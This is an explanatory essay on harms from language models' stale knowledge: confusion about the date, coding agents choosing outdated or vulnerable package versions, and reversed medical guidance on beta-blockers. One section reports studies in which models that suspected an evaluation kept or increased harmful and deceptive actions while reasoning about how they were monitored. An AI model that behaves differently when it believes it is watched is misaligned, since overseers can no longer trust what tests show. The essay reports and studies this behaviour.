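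Most of those targets are years in which no model will ever be deployed. A developer usually needs to move the date by only a year or two, and a success rate averaged over three and a half centuries is a poor guide to how well that would work. Gemini 3 was also not tested.

More fundamentally, van Adrichem and colleagues measured models' choice of verb tense, and did not test whether a model with an implied year of 2022 is more likely to reject a genuine article from 2026, give outdated advice or mistake a real task for an exercise. In a further experiment, they replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", and OLMo 2 favoured the past tense even for events after its training data ended. The implied year therefore seems to be tied to year numbers, and may not reflect a general sense of which events have happened.

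The resemblance to Gemini's reasoning still suggests a connection. A prompt can get a model to say that it is 2026 while its pre-training associations still place 2026 in the future. Researchers could test the connection by taking a model that doubts recent news, editing the year it implicitly assumes, and checking whether the doubts disappear.

### Dates and facts in the system prompt

Developers usually deal with the problem by writing the date and a few recent facts into the system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that Claude's web and mobile apps supply up-to-date information, such as the current date, at the start of every conversation. Some models readily accept such a date. In *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, sphelps asked ChatGPT 5.5 what it could infer from its conversation, and the model reported confidence of about 99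 per cent or more in the supplied date, 9 May 2026.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the text in use from 9 November, includes a placeholder that software replaces with the current date and time, and gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of May 2026. Anthropic instructs Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would when talking to someone from the current date. This presents the gap between the two dates as normal, the idea missing from Gemini's reasoning.

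The prompt also includes a notice about events after the cutoff. Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026, suspended access to them on 12 June because of American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The company tells Claude that the notice is its only source for these events, and instructs it to confirm them if asked and to check for later developments when it can search. For other claims about events after May 2026, Claude should neither confirm nor deny what it cannot verify. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) sets the same rule with a June cutoff. A chatbot that followed this rule, even without searching, would not have told *Wired* that Maduro had not been captured.

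One correction in the Opus 5 prompt could prevent a more serious harm. Anthropic tells Claude to direct people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because another organisation, NEDA, no longer has a helpline. NEDA closed it in 2023, so even models with recent cutoffs still need such corrections.

A prompt like this works only for the facts someone thought to include, which are mainly about Anthropic's own products. No company could list every law, drug warning and software command that has changed. The list also needs updating. The 30 October version named Fable 5.1 among the latest models, and ten days later Anthropic had to change that entry to Fable 5.2.

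The rule about withholding judgement on events after the cutoff works only if the stated cutoff is accurate. Shankar's quiz suggested that Opus 5 has little more information about recent events than its predecessors with a January cutoff. If he is right, the cutoff in the prompt is several months too late, and the rule does not cover an event in March that is missing from Claude's training data.

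Prompts also differ between products. Anthropic's updates to its apps' prompts do not apply to the Claude API, which other companies use to build on the model, so those companies have to supply the date and other facts themselves. The programmer Simon Willison points out that Anthropic leaves important parts of the apps' prompts unpublished, so outsiders cannot fully check them.

Google recommends its own wording to developers. According to a copy on the third-party site Tabbit, it instructs the model to use the supplied date when writing search queries and adds "Remember it is 2026 this year". An earlier copy has the same sentence with 2025. A developer who pasted that version into a product and never updated it would have been giving the model the wrong year since January 2026. Tabbit advises having software fill in the year.

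The recommended wording also gives January 2025 as the model's cutoff. Google wrote it for Gemini 3 Flash, but Tabbit offers it as a starting point for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose stated cutoff is fourteen months later. Even a correct prompt may fail; Google Cloud warns in its guide to Gemini 3 that the model may answer from its own knowledge instead of the supplied material when the two conflict.

### When real work looks like a test

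A model that mistakes current events for fiction or a test may conclude that its actions have no real effects. An agent with access to a company's email and servers could then carelessly send a message or delete a file. There is good evidence that an unfamiliar date can make a model suspect that it is being tested or shown fiction, but much less evidence that this suspicion leads to harm.

The clearest evaluation case comes from Andon Labs, which has models run simulated businesses. *You can’t eval GPT5 anymore* explains that the company sets its simulations in the future so that it can give later models the same test. But OpenAI had begun giving its GPT-5 models the real date. One of them, gpt-5-mini, noticed that the user's date, 10 August 2026, conflicted with its system date, 17 September 2025, and proposed asking the user whether to simulate from the later date. Once it had recognised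 the simulation, it began to remark on other artificial features, such as how easy it was to buy from suppliers.

This suspicion was correct because gpt-5-mini compared the user's date with a reliable one. Gemini also reacted to a date later than it expected, but its suspicion about the *Charlie Kirk Show* results was wrong because it compared a reliable date with its own outdated assumption.

Many other reports of suspicion have nothing to do with dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told evaluators "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" during a test of political flattery that the evaluators themselves called "somewhat clumsy" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI traced similar remarks by its o3 model to a phase of capabilities training, during which the share of responses in alignment tests that mentioned a possible test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Updating these models' knowledge would probably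 not have removed the suspicion.

These studies do help show how a model behaves when it suspects a test. In many of OpenAI's alignment scenarios, harmful or deceptive actions stayed about as frequent or became more frequent, even though the model often reasoned about how someone might be grading or monitoring it. These results do not support the view that a model that behaves well during tests will also behave well when it mistakes real work for a test. PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind*, a summary of a post by DeepMind's Senthooran Rajamanoharan, reports that models may behave worse when they are aware of an evaluation. A model that treats a scenario as a puzzle may reason that nobody can get hurt.

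It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT responses. One user of Gemini 3 in the coding tool Cursor reported doubts about the date in a substantial fraction of conversations, but people are more likely to post about a model when it behaves oddly.

The documented harm so far is small. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* reports that the model offered to add references for some statements about a war while a user was converting a website to a new format in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Every link was dead, and the model's explanation was that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. Gemini's web app later gave the same user several current, high-quality links. Models also invent links for other reasons, and an explanation given afterwards is weak evidence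 of the cause. Still, this is the kind of mistake the argument predicts, because made-up references that would be normal in a story are misleading on a real website.

### The value of doubting strange claims

A model has good reason to doubt what people tell it. Attackers plant false documents for AI agents to read, and an agent that accepted any surprising claim would be easy to steer. A user might also give a false date to persuade a model that an embargo had ended or a contract had expired. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that an adversary could manipulate a model's idea of the year to trigger behaviour planted in it beforehand. In Karpathy's conversation, with search switched off, the model could not rule out forgery.

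Stubbornness about the date is poor protection, however. One user in the thread about Gemini 2.5 showed the model a picture from a security camera, and it objected that the year was wrong. The user played along and eventually convinced it that the year was still 2024 and that he was sending it information from 2025. The model accepted this more readily than the possibility that it had the date wrong. A wary model should question its own assumption about the date, which dates from its training, as closely as it questions users' claims.

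A model can also remain unsure whether a situation is real and still act safely. Suppose it puts the chance that the situation is real at r. Treating a real situation as a test costs H, and treating a test as real costs a smaller amount s. It should then behave as though the situation is real whenever

r × H > (1 − r) × s

If H is 100 times s, this holds for any r above about 1 per cent. A model that was 95 per cent sure that 2026 was a simulation would still have reason to check its links and ask before deleting anything. Above about 99 per cent, the rule no longer gives the model a reason to take these precautions. Gemini may have been that sure, since it called the real search results about the vice-president "almost certainly simulated".

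## Coding agents that work from old knowledge of software

A coding agent is a language model combined with a program, called the harness, that lets the model edit files, run commands and read the results until a programming task is done. The agent acts on its own beliefs, whereas a person who reads a false answer about Venezuela can check the news before acting. If the model takes an old version of a package for the current one, it writes that version into the project, possibly without ever stating the belief in a form that a person could dispute. The computer may then download and run that version before anyone has looked.

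### How software moves

Most programs depend on libraries, collections of ready-made code that other people maintain. A program calls a library's functions by name, and a file called a manifest lists which version of each library to install. PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, once had a function called torch.gels for least-squares problems. In August 2019, PyTorch's developers deprecated torch.gels, which means they told programmers to stop using it because it would eventually be removed. They offered torch.lstsq instead, but in June 2021 they deprecated that too, in favour of torch.linalg.lstsq.

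Some updates change what a function does without changing its name. In scikit-learn, another Python library, a random forest combined 10 decision trees by default until version 0.22 raised the number to 100, so code that relies on the default now gives different predictions. A version can also become unsafe without changing, when someone finds a security flaw in it and publishes the flaw in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities.

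Training data is weighted towards old usage even when the change came well before the cutoff. Suppose programmers used a function for five years and its maintainers replaced it one year before a model's cutoff. Even if everyone switched at once and kept writing code at the same rate, the training data would contain five old examples for each new one. Most people don't switch at once, and *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that developers eventually update only 22 per cent of outdated calls.

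*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting delay in ten models. The median library version that each model named had come out 9 to 31 months before that model's cutoff. Both ends of that range are uncertain because the researchers got those two models' cutoffs by asking the models, which is unreliable. For GPT-5.4, whose cutoff OpenAI publishes, the gap was about 16 months, so its knowledge of library versions effectively ends well before its stated cutoff.

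### One mistake that shows and one that doesn't

Suppose a company asks an agent for a program that fits a model to customer data and encrypts the results. The agent calls torch.lstsq for the fitting. PyTorch no longer supports that function, so the program stops at that line with an error message that gives the replacement. The agent changes the call and runs the program again, so its outdated knowledge delays the work by about a minute.

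Now suppose the agent gets every function right but writes version 41.0.3 of the library cryptography into the manifest. Wang, Wu and colleagues count seven known vulnerabilities in this real release. Suppose also that the one that matters to this company became public a month after the model's cutoff. The package installs, the program encrypts and decrypts data correctly, and every test passes, because the flaw has no effect until an attacker exploits it. If asked whether the version was safe, the agent could honestly answer that it knew of no problem.

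PyTorch itself had changed, so running the program showed that the model was wrong. The copy of the cryptography package has stayed the same since its release, and only what people know about it has changed. That information is in a public database, but nothing in the task leads the agent to look there.

### Deprecated functions and mixed-up versions

Wang, Huang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. They found 28,125 functions in public code that called one or the other, cut each off just before the line with the call, and had seven models write that line. The models called either function of the pair in 9 to 23 per cent of cases, since many other lines would also have made sense. When they did, they used the deprecated one 25 to 38 per cent of the time.

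The surrounding code strongly affected which call the models used. They used the deprecated call 70 to 90 per cent of the time in functions that had originally contained it, compared with 9 to 18 per cent in functions that had contained the replacement. The sample had about twice as many current functions as outdated ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate of deprecated calls would have been between 36 and 49 per cent.

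These were small or early models, such as GPT-3.5, and they completed single lines without running anything. The old call may also have been correct in some cases, because a project that still uses PyTorch 1.8 needs torch.lstsq.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) removed that ambiguity by telling the model which version to write for. It posed 328 Python problems about documented changes in 26 libraries and ran each answer against hidden tests. One problem asked for a chart using version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with an option called bw, which that version had deprecated in favour of two others. The best models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o1, solved about half the problems.

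All the library versions dated from 2014 to 2023, within the training period of most of the models. The models had therefore probably seen the right usage, along with several others, and failed to connect it with the version number. A later cutoff would not fix this, because it would add another version to confuse with the rest. Deleting the old knowledge would not fix it either. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) compares eight methods for making models forget deprecated functions, but a model that had forgotten torch.lstsq could not maintain the projects that still depend on it.

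### Which versions models choose

Wang, Wu and colleagues gave their ten models 1,000 programming questions from the forum Stack Overflow and asked them to note a version beside each library they used. The researchers then looked up every version in a vulnerability database. Between 37 and 56 per cent of the tasks involved at least one version with a known flaw, and most of the flawed versions were rated high or critical in severity. The models also tended to choose the same versions. For requests, a library with more than 50 releases, three quarters of the version notes gave 2.31.0. A flaw in a commonly chosen version therefore spreads to many projects at once.

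The headline range overstates the effect of the models' version choices. Where a model named no version, the researchers filled in the latest release as of February 2026 and counted its flaws too. The most frequent vulnerable entry, Django 6.0.1, is probably one of these, since the Django version the models named most often was 4.2.0. GPT-5.4's results allow a fairer comparison. When it named versions for 95 per cent of libraries, 46 per cent of tasks had a known flaw. When it wrote a separate manifest and left out nearly all the version numbers, the researchers filled in the latest releases, and 28 per cent of tasks still had a known flaw. The 18-percentage-point difference is a better estimate of the harm from outdated choices.

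For each model, between 72 and 91 per cent of the flaws were public before its cutoff. The worked example above, in which the flaw appears after the cutoff, is therefore less common than cases in which the warning was already public by the cutoff but the model did not apply it when choosing a version. A model may be able to describe a vulnerability when asked about it by name and still recommend the version that contains it.

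About 11 per cent of the version numbers were invalid, mostly because the model had made them up. Making up a version is the less dangerous error here, because a version that doesn't exist can't be installed.

The rates are far lower in real projects. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined 117,062 library changes in GitHub pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. When agents added or updated a library, they picked a version with an already published flaw in 2.46 per cent of cases, compared with 1.64 per cent for humans. A patched version was available in 87 per cent of the agents' cases. Much of the gap between the two studies arises because Wang, Wu and colleagues studied only libraries with at least one recorded flaw and counted a whole task as exposed if any of its libraries was affected.

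The agents' mistakes were also harder to repair. Fixing them required moving to a new major version, which often breaks existing code, in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for humans. Overall, the agents introduced 924 vulnerable versions and fixed 826, while the humans introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. Singla and colleagues did not know whether the two groups had similar tasks, and some of the humans may have been working specifically on security updates.

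The newest evidence comes from *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), which gave two current agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 60 tasks three times each. No task mentioned a library, so the agents had to choose what to use. Among runs in which the agent declared the expected library, Opus chose a version older than the latest release in 29 per cent and DeepSeek in 39 per cent.

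These averages combine very different results for different kinds of software. In projects that used the main package systems for Python and JavaScript, neither agent declared an outdated version in any run, mostly because the agents installed packages with commands that fetch the latest release automatically. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests, has no such command, and both agents declared outdated versions for it in every run. They typically wrote version 4 of a standard component whose latest release was 7.0.1. For Java libraries, Opus looked up the current version in 24 of 30 runs and declared an outdated one in 20 per cent, while DeepSeek looked it up in 14 and declared an outdated one in 63 per cent.

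Choosing an outdated version isn't always a mistake. Both agents chose an old release of the Kotlin language for a project that had to run on Java 7, which newer Kotlin releases don't support. Sharma and colleagues did not count how many of the outdated versions had security flaws.

### Documentation and registry checks

Documentation helped the models in *GitChameleon 2.0* only moderately. When Misra and colleagues retrieved relevant pages for GPT-4.1, its success rate rose from 48.5 to 58.5 per cent. Later tests by software companies found much larger gains, though each company was testing help for its own product.

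Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes tests of a coding agent on Next.js, the company's framework for building websites. The tests targeted functions in version 16 that were missing from the models' training data. Without documentation, the agent passed 53 per cent of the tests. The pass rate stayed the same when Vercel packaged the documentation as a "skill", a set of files the agent can open when it judges it needs them. In 56 per cent of cases, the agent never opened the skill. Telling the agent explicitly to use the skill raised the pass rate to 79 per cent, and keeping an index of the documentation always in the agent's view raised it to 100 per cent.

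As in the Maduro case, the model had to decide whether to search, and the index worked because it removed that decision. Since version 16.3, Next.js has included in each project a warning to agents that the framework's functions and file structure may differ from their training data.

Google had the same trouble with the library that programmers use to call its Gemini models. In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) gave models 117 prompts asking for code and failed any answer that used an old library. They did not test whether the code otherwise worked. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 6.8 per cent of the time. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 28.2 to 96.6 per cent with a documentation skill, according to Google's summary. Schmid and McDonald also warn that users have to update the skill by hand, so an old copy could eventually do more harm than good.

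A general warning barely reduces coding agents' use of insecure versions. When Wang, Wu and colleagues told their models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities, the share of exposed tasks fell by 2.2 percentage points at most, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 50.5 to 54.8 per cent. Giving the models a list of safe versions cut Sonnet's rate to 15 per cent and GPT-5.4's from 46 to 11 per cent. On a separate set of programming tasks, the list also raised the share of Sonnet's programs that passed their tests from 7 to 46 per cent, because many of the old versions it had been choosing could not be installed together or on a modern version of Python.

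Sharma and colleagues built the lookup into the harness. Their program, YUL, intercepts each change to a manifest and compares the versions in it with the registry, the public server that distributes the packages. If a version is out of date, YUL blocks the change and names the release to use. Among runs in which the agent first wrote an old version, 93 per cent of Opus's and 96 per cent of DeepSeek's ended on the latest release. YUL's main advantage over a skill or an instruction is that it does not rely on the agent to detect that its knowledge may be out of date.

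Always taking the latest release is also risky, because attackers sometimes slip malicious code into a new version of a trusted package. Some projects wait several days before updating so that others can discover such problems first. YUL as described would lead an agent to adopt the new version immediately.

### When an agent rejects a valid name

In June 2025 a developer switched a program from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4. Bugbot, an automatic reviewer from the code-editor company Cursor, reported the change as a bug. Its warning was that the new name was invalid because "Claude 4" did not exist, and that requests to the model would fail. Anthropic had released Claude 4 the month before. The developer quoted the warning in a post on Cursor's forum, *FALSE BUG*, and guessed that Bugbot was using an older model that had not been given the current date.

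Google's coding assistant apparently changed users' code, whereas Bugbot only commented on it. In *Gemini 2.5 flash 04-17 is too sticky on Gemini Code Assistant*, a user reports that the assistant kept replacing the newly released gemini-2.5-flash with the name of a preview version from April. The user blamed the assistant's built-in guidelines, which mentioned only the preview, so the outdated name may have come from its instructions rather than its training.

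Such a replacement can work for a while and then fail completely, because providers shut down old models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) points out that every request to a model fails from its shutdown date. Providers can give as little as two weeks' notice for previews. By putting back the preview's name, the assistant would have replaced a stable model with one that was likely to be shut down sooner.

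Both accounts come from single users. The records of the YUL experiment are better evidence, because they include DeepSeek's reasoning. When YUL told the agent to use version 7 of a GitHub Actions component, DeepSeek reasoned in one run that "v7 doesn't exist" and that the message might be a prompt injection. It raised this suspicion in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs. Sometimes it checked the official source and accepted the correction, but two runs ended with the old version still in place.

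Opus accepted the same corrections without suspicion. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness. Claude Code, which ran Opus, labels such messages as coming from a check the user installed, while the harness around DeepSeek passed them on as errors of unknown origin. As with Karpathy and Gemini 3, whether the model believed a surprising correction depended partly on where it seemed to come from.

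### What tests and compilers miss

Programmers can reasonably reply to much of this that software gets checked. A compiler rejects a call to a function that doesn't exist, and tests show whether a program gives the right results. These checks catch most uses of removed functions and impossible versions, and agents make good use of the error messages. When Misra and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the error from one visible test, its success rate on the hidden tests rose from 48.5 to 63.4 per cent.

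However, its success rate on the visible tests rose much further, from 49.1 to 76.8 per cent. The two rates were almost equal before the model saw the errors and 13 points apart afterwards. Some repairs passed the visible test without making the program correct. Compilers are an even weaker check. In Vercel's trials without documentation, 84 per cent of the agent's programs built successfully, but only 63 per cent passed the tests.

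Even the removed function can lead to a silent error. When PyTorch's developers moved torch.lstsq, they also reversed the order of its two arguments. An agent that changes only the name gets a program that runs but solves the wrong problem. A test with a known answer would catch this, and might catch a changed default, if someone wrote one. But if the agent writes both the program and the test from the same outdated belief, the test will pass despite the mistake. Tests also often replace calls to outside services with imitations, which will accept the name of a model the provider has shut down.

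Ordinary tests would not detect the flaw in cryptography 41.0.3, because the program works as intended. Singla and colleagues criticise the usual benchmarks for coding agents because an agent can get full marks for passing the tests while adding a vulnerable library. Security scanners and update services such as Dependabot detect known flaws by comparing the package versions in a project with a current list. But they usually run after someone has uploaded the code, and by then an agent may have been running the package for hours on a machine that holds passwords and customer data. They also miss flaws that no one has published yet.

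## Medical advice that has since been reversed

An outdated medical treatment rarely fails as clearly as a program that calls a deleted function and stops with an error message. A patient taking a drug that no longer helps usually looks the same as one taking a drug that does. It took trials with thousands of patients to cast doubt on a drug routinely prescribed after heart attacks, and a language model trained on decades of earlier advice may still recommend it.

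### How medical guidance changes

Doctors take much of their guidance from clinical practice guidelines and systematic reviews. Specialist societies and health authorities publish the guidelines, which grade the evidence and make recommendations. Systematic reviews draw a conclusion from all the research on a single question. Cochrane, the best-known organisation producing such reviews, updates many of them as new trials appear. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) identified 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once by January 2024. The conclusion had changed for 512 of them, or one in three.

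Complete reversals are a minority of these changes. Most often, Cochrane's reviewers first found too little evidence and later reached a clear answer. Guidelines show a similar pattern. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of guidelines. Only 148 of these withdrew or replaced a recommendation. The rest added advice or adjusted a dose, a threshold or the group of patients covered.

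As with software, old medical advice appears more often than new advice in the training data, so a model can miss a change that came years before its cutoff. Even an article announcing a reversal has to describe the old advice. Vladika and colleagues examined this imbalance in OLMo 2, whose training data is public, by searching the data for the title of every review in their collection. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest.

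### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Beta-blockers make the heart beat more slowly and less forcefully by blocking the effects of adrenaline and related hormones. Early trials in heart attack survivors showed that two of them, timolol and propranolol, reduced deaths and repeat heart attacks. A pooled analysis in the late 1990s found a 23 per cent reduction in mortality. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidelines therefore recommended lifelong treatment for every survivor who could safely take the drugs.

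Most of those trials took place before doctors routinely reopened the blocked artery within hours, and before today's preventive drugs were available. Many patients' hearts now still pump normally afterwards. Cardiologists measure this by the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. An ejection fraction of 50 per cent or more counts as preserved, and 40 to 49 per cent as mildly reduced. The benefit of beta-blockers below 40 per cent is undisputed, so the recent trials concentrated on patients at 40 per cent or above.

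| Trial | Ejection fraction | Outcomes counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI (2024) | 50% or more | Death, heart attack | No reduction with beta-blockers |
| REBOOT (2025) | Above 40% | Death, heart attack, hospital admission for heart failure | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK (2025) | 40% or more | Death, heart attack, heart failure, stroke, unplanned reopening of an artery, dangerous heart rhythm | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.98) |
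| SMART-DECISION (2026) | 40% or more, after at least a year on the drug | Death, heart attack, hospital admission for heart failure | 0.80 (0.57 to 1.13) for stopping |

The numbers are hazard ratios with 95 per cent confidence intervals. A ratio below 1 means fewer events with beta-blockers in REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK, and fewer events among patients who stopped taking them in SMART-DECISION.

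The two large trials of 2025, compared in *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, appear to contradict each other. Among 8,438 patients in Spain and Italy, REBOOT's investigators found no difference between those on beta-blockers and the rest. Among 5,574 in Denmark and Norway, 14.2 per cent of those on beta-blockers had one of the events that trial counted, against 16.3 per cent of the rest, or one event avoided for every 48 people treated for about three and a half years. The confidence intervals overlap, so a small benefit is compatible with both results. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* attributes much of the disagreement to the Nordic trial's longer list of outcomes. *Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* adds that more of the Nordic patients had a mildly reduced ejection fraction and fewer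 took the other modern drugs.

Researchers then pooled the patients' individual records and grouped them by ejection fraction. Beta-blockers reduced the combined risk of death, another heart attack or admission for heart failure in the 40 to 49 per cent group. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025) used data from five trials to study patients at 50 per cent or more. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, reports that this analysis found no benefit for any outcome or subgroup.

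Whether people already taking the drug should stop is a separate question. The American College of Cardiology's *SMART-DECISION* (2026) describes a trial of 2,540 stable patients in South Korea. The trial's investigators concluded in *Discontinuation of Beta-Blocker Therapy after Myocardial Infarction* that stopping after the first year was no worse than continuing. Cosentino and colleagues still call the evidence on stopping conflicting because earlier data pointed to risks from withdrawal.

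### Which guideline counts as current

The guidelines have only partly followed the trials. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines on heart attacks, published in 2023 before any of these results, strongly recommend beta-blockers up to an ejection fraction of 40 per cent and recommend them less strongly above it. The American guideline of 2025 strongly recommends starting them within 24 hours for all patients who can take them, whatever their ejection fraction. The REDUCE-AMI result was available when it was written, but those of the two larger trials were not. A separate American guideline on chronic heart disease makes a weak recommendation to reassess the drug after a year if the ejection fraction is at least 50 per cent and the patient has no other reason to take it.

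Jernberg, who worked on REDUCE-AMI, argues that the guidelines should no longer support routine long-term use of beta-blockers in this group. The ESC's 2026 heart failure guideline recommends them for people with an ejection fraction below 50 per cent, which fits the pooled results, but it does not replace the 2023 advice on heart attacks. The question was still open in August 2026. ESC's *No more beta-blockers for post-myocardial infarction patients* (2026) lists a debate at the society's congress that month, with one speaker for the motion and one against.

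Suppose a heart attack survivor with an ejection fraction of 58 per cent and no other heart problem asks a model whether he needs a beta-blocker. If it replies that every survivor should take one for life, it repeats advice that is no longer in any of these guidelines. If it tells him to start one, the answer matches the 2025 American guideline but conflicts with the pooled trials. The most useful answer would give both positions, with their dates, and tell him to discuss the choice with his cardiologist.

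Oversimplifying the new evidence would also be dangerous. A model that learned only the headline that heart attack patients no longer need beta-blockers might tell someone with an ejection fraction of 45 per cent to stop a drug that probably protects them.

### Tests of remembered medical advice

Models do well on much settled medical knowledge. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 94 per cent of questions from American Heart Association guidelines. Of its 158 errors, 115 concerned recommendations with the same weak grade as the advice to reassess beta-blockers after a year. A high overall score can therefore hide errors on advice that doctors are still revising.

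Vladika and colleagues turned 16,501 Cochrane reviews into questions and asked eight models, without a search tool, whether research supported a claim, refuted it or left it undecided. For the 512 questions whose answer had changed, they scored the models twice, against Cochrane's latest conclusion and against the previous one. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine how often a model's verdicts are right with how many of the correct verdicts it finds. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing would score about 33.

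| Model | All questions | Changed questions, latest conclusion | Changed questions, previous conclusion | Answers that matched the previous conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 31.1 | 34.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 45.7 | 33.7 | 33.9 | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 33.9 | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3 | 34.1 | 26.7 | 32.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 37.9 | 33.2 | 29.3 | 32.0% |

Six of the eight models scored higher when graded against the previous conclusion than against the latest one. These scores don't fully support Vladika and colleagues' conclusion that all eight models consistently rely on outdated knowledge. On the changed questions, most models did about as well as random guessing under either standard, and guessing would match the previous conclusion a third of the time. These questions may also be inherently harder, since conclusions tend to change where the evidence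 is closely balanced.

The models' explanations are more convincing evidence. The researchers read many of them and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. When asked whether probiotics protect very premature babies from a severe bowel disease, Mistral answered yes and cited a 2014 Cochrane review that strongly supported giving probiotics. In their 2023 update, Cochrane's reviewers judged the evidence too uncertain to guide practice and called for larger trials.

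Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, designed a test that separates outdated answers from other mistakes. They compared successive guidelines from the same organisations and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions. Each offered the new recommendation, the old one, two plausible alternatives that neither guideline contained, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the new recommendation 70.7 per cent of the time, the old one 15.1 per cent and an alternative 2.9 per cent. About 84 per cent of the wrong recommendations it chose were therefore the old one, compared with the 33 per cent expected if it had chosen at random among the three wrong recommendations. Part of this difference may arise because the alternatives, which another language model wrote, looked less credible than advice that doctors once followed.

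Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the models' cutoffs. The researchers suggest that newer advice appears less often in training data, which would fit the counts from OLMo 2. But when they changed the year in the question and asked what the older guideline had recommended, accuracy fell to between 25 and 54 per cent of its level for the newer one. If frequency in the training data alone explained the results, the older guideline should have been easier to recall.

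The models seem to have learned both versions of the advice without firmly connecting them to dates. Guan and colleagues tested this by asking them whether the old and new recommendations were valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at about the right year in only 3.6 per cent of cases, and its answers changed back and forth irregularly in 78 per cent. Coding models that confuse library versions have a similar problem.

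Tests of medical knowledge can also go out of date. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on current American cancer guidelines. Its accuracy on lung cancer cases rose from 44.8 to 58.4 per cent on a test based on those guidelines, but fell from 32.7 to 23.2 per cent on an older test whose answers were largely obsolete. A hospital using the older test to choose between the original and the updated model would have chosen the original, which was less accurate under current guidelines.

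### Giving the model the new guideline

Giving a model the current guideline helps a great deal. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 on five hepatitis B cases, written so that the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines called for different treatment. The test took place a few days after the 2024 guideline came out. Seven physicians judged GPT-4's advice 51 per cent consistent with the new guideline when it relied on stored knowledge, and 91 per cent consistent when it had the text.

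A model can get a revision partly wrong even when it is given the new evidence. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models an old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and asked what the recommendation should now be. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0 per cent of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6 per cent, but included every important part of the revision in only 77.9 per cent. Two physicians separately assessed a sample of 300 answers, which deliberately included extra cases of some difficult kinds. They found 144 incomplete and judged 61 of those clinically wrong.

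The small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely kept outdated content more often when the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7 per cent of cases) than when it had added something new (3.0 per cent). The beta-blocker evidence warrants changing the strength or certainty of the recommendation and narrowing the group of patients it covers.

### From a wrong answer to an injured patient

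An outdated answer may reach a patient directly or through a clinician. Gieser, Pudasaini and Müller (2025), in *Comparing German medical guidelines with recommendations by large language models*, write that medical professionals often ask language models about diagnosis and treatment because this is faster than searching the guidelines. Bad advice to stop a prescription drug can take effect the same day, because a patient can stop without anyone's agreement. Starting one normally requires a prescriber and a pharmacist, either of whom may object.

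Doctors do catch errors when they look for them. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a model's advice on breathing support in 20 cases. The advice matched the guidelines in 95 per cent of cases, but the physicians agreed with it overall in only 65 per cent, and they found clinically significant errors in three explanations. They had set aside time to examine each answer, which a doctor between appointments may not be able to do.

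Outdated advice is harder to catch than an invented drug or dose, which a doctor may not recognize and cannot find in any reference work. The doctor may have learned the old advice in training and followed it for years, as colleagues did. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that many physicians are unaware of changes because there are so many guidelines, they are updated often, and physicians lack time. A pharmacist checking for a wrong dose or a dangerous combination would have little reason to question a beta-blocker after a heart attack.

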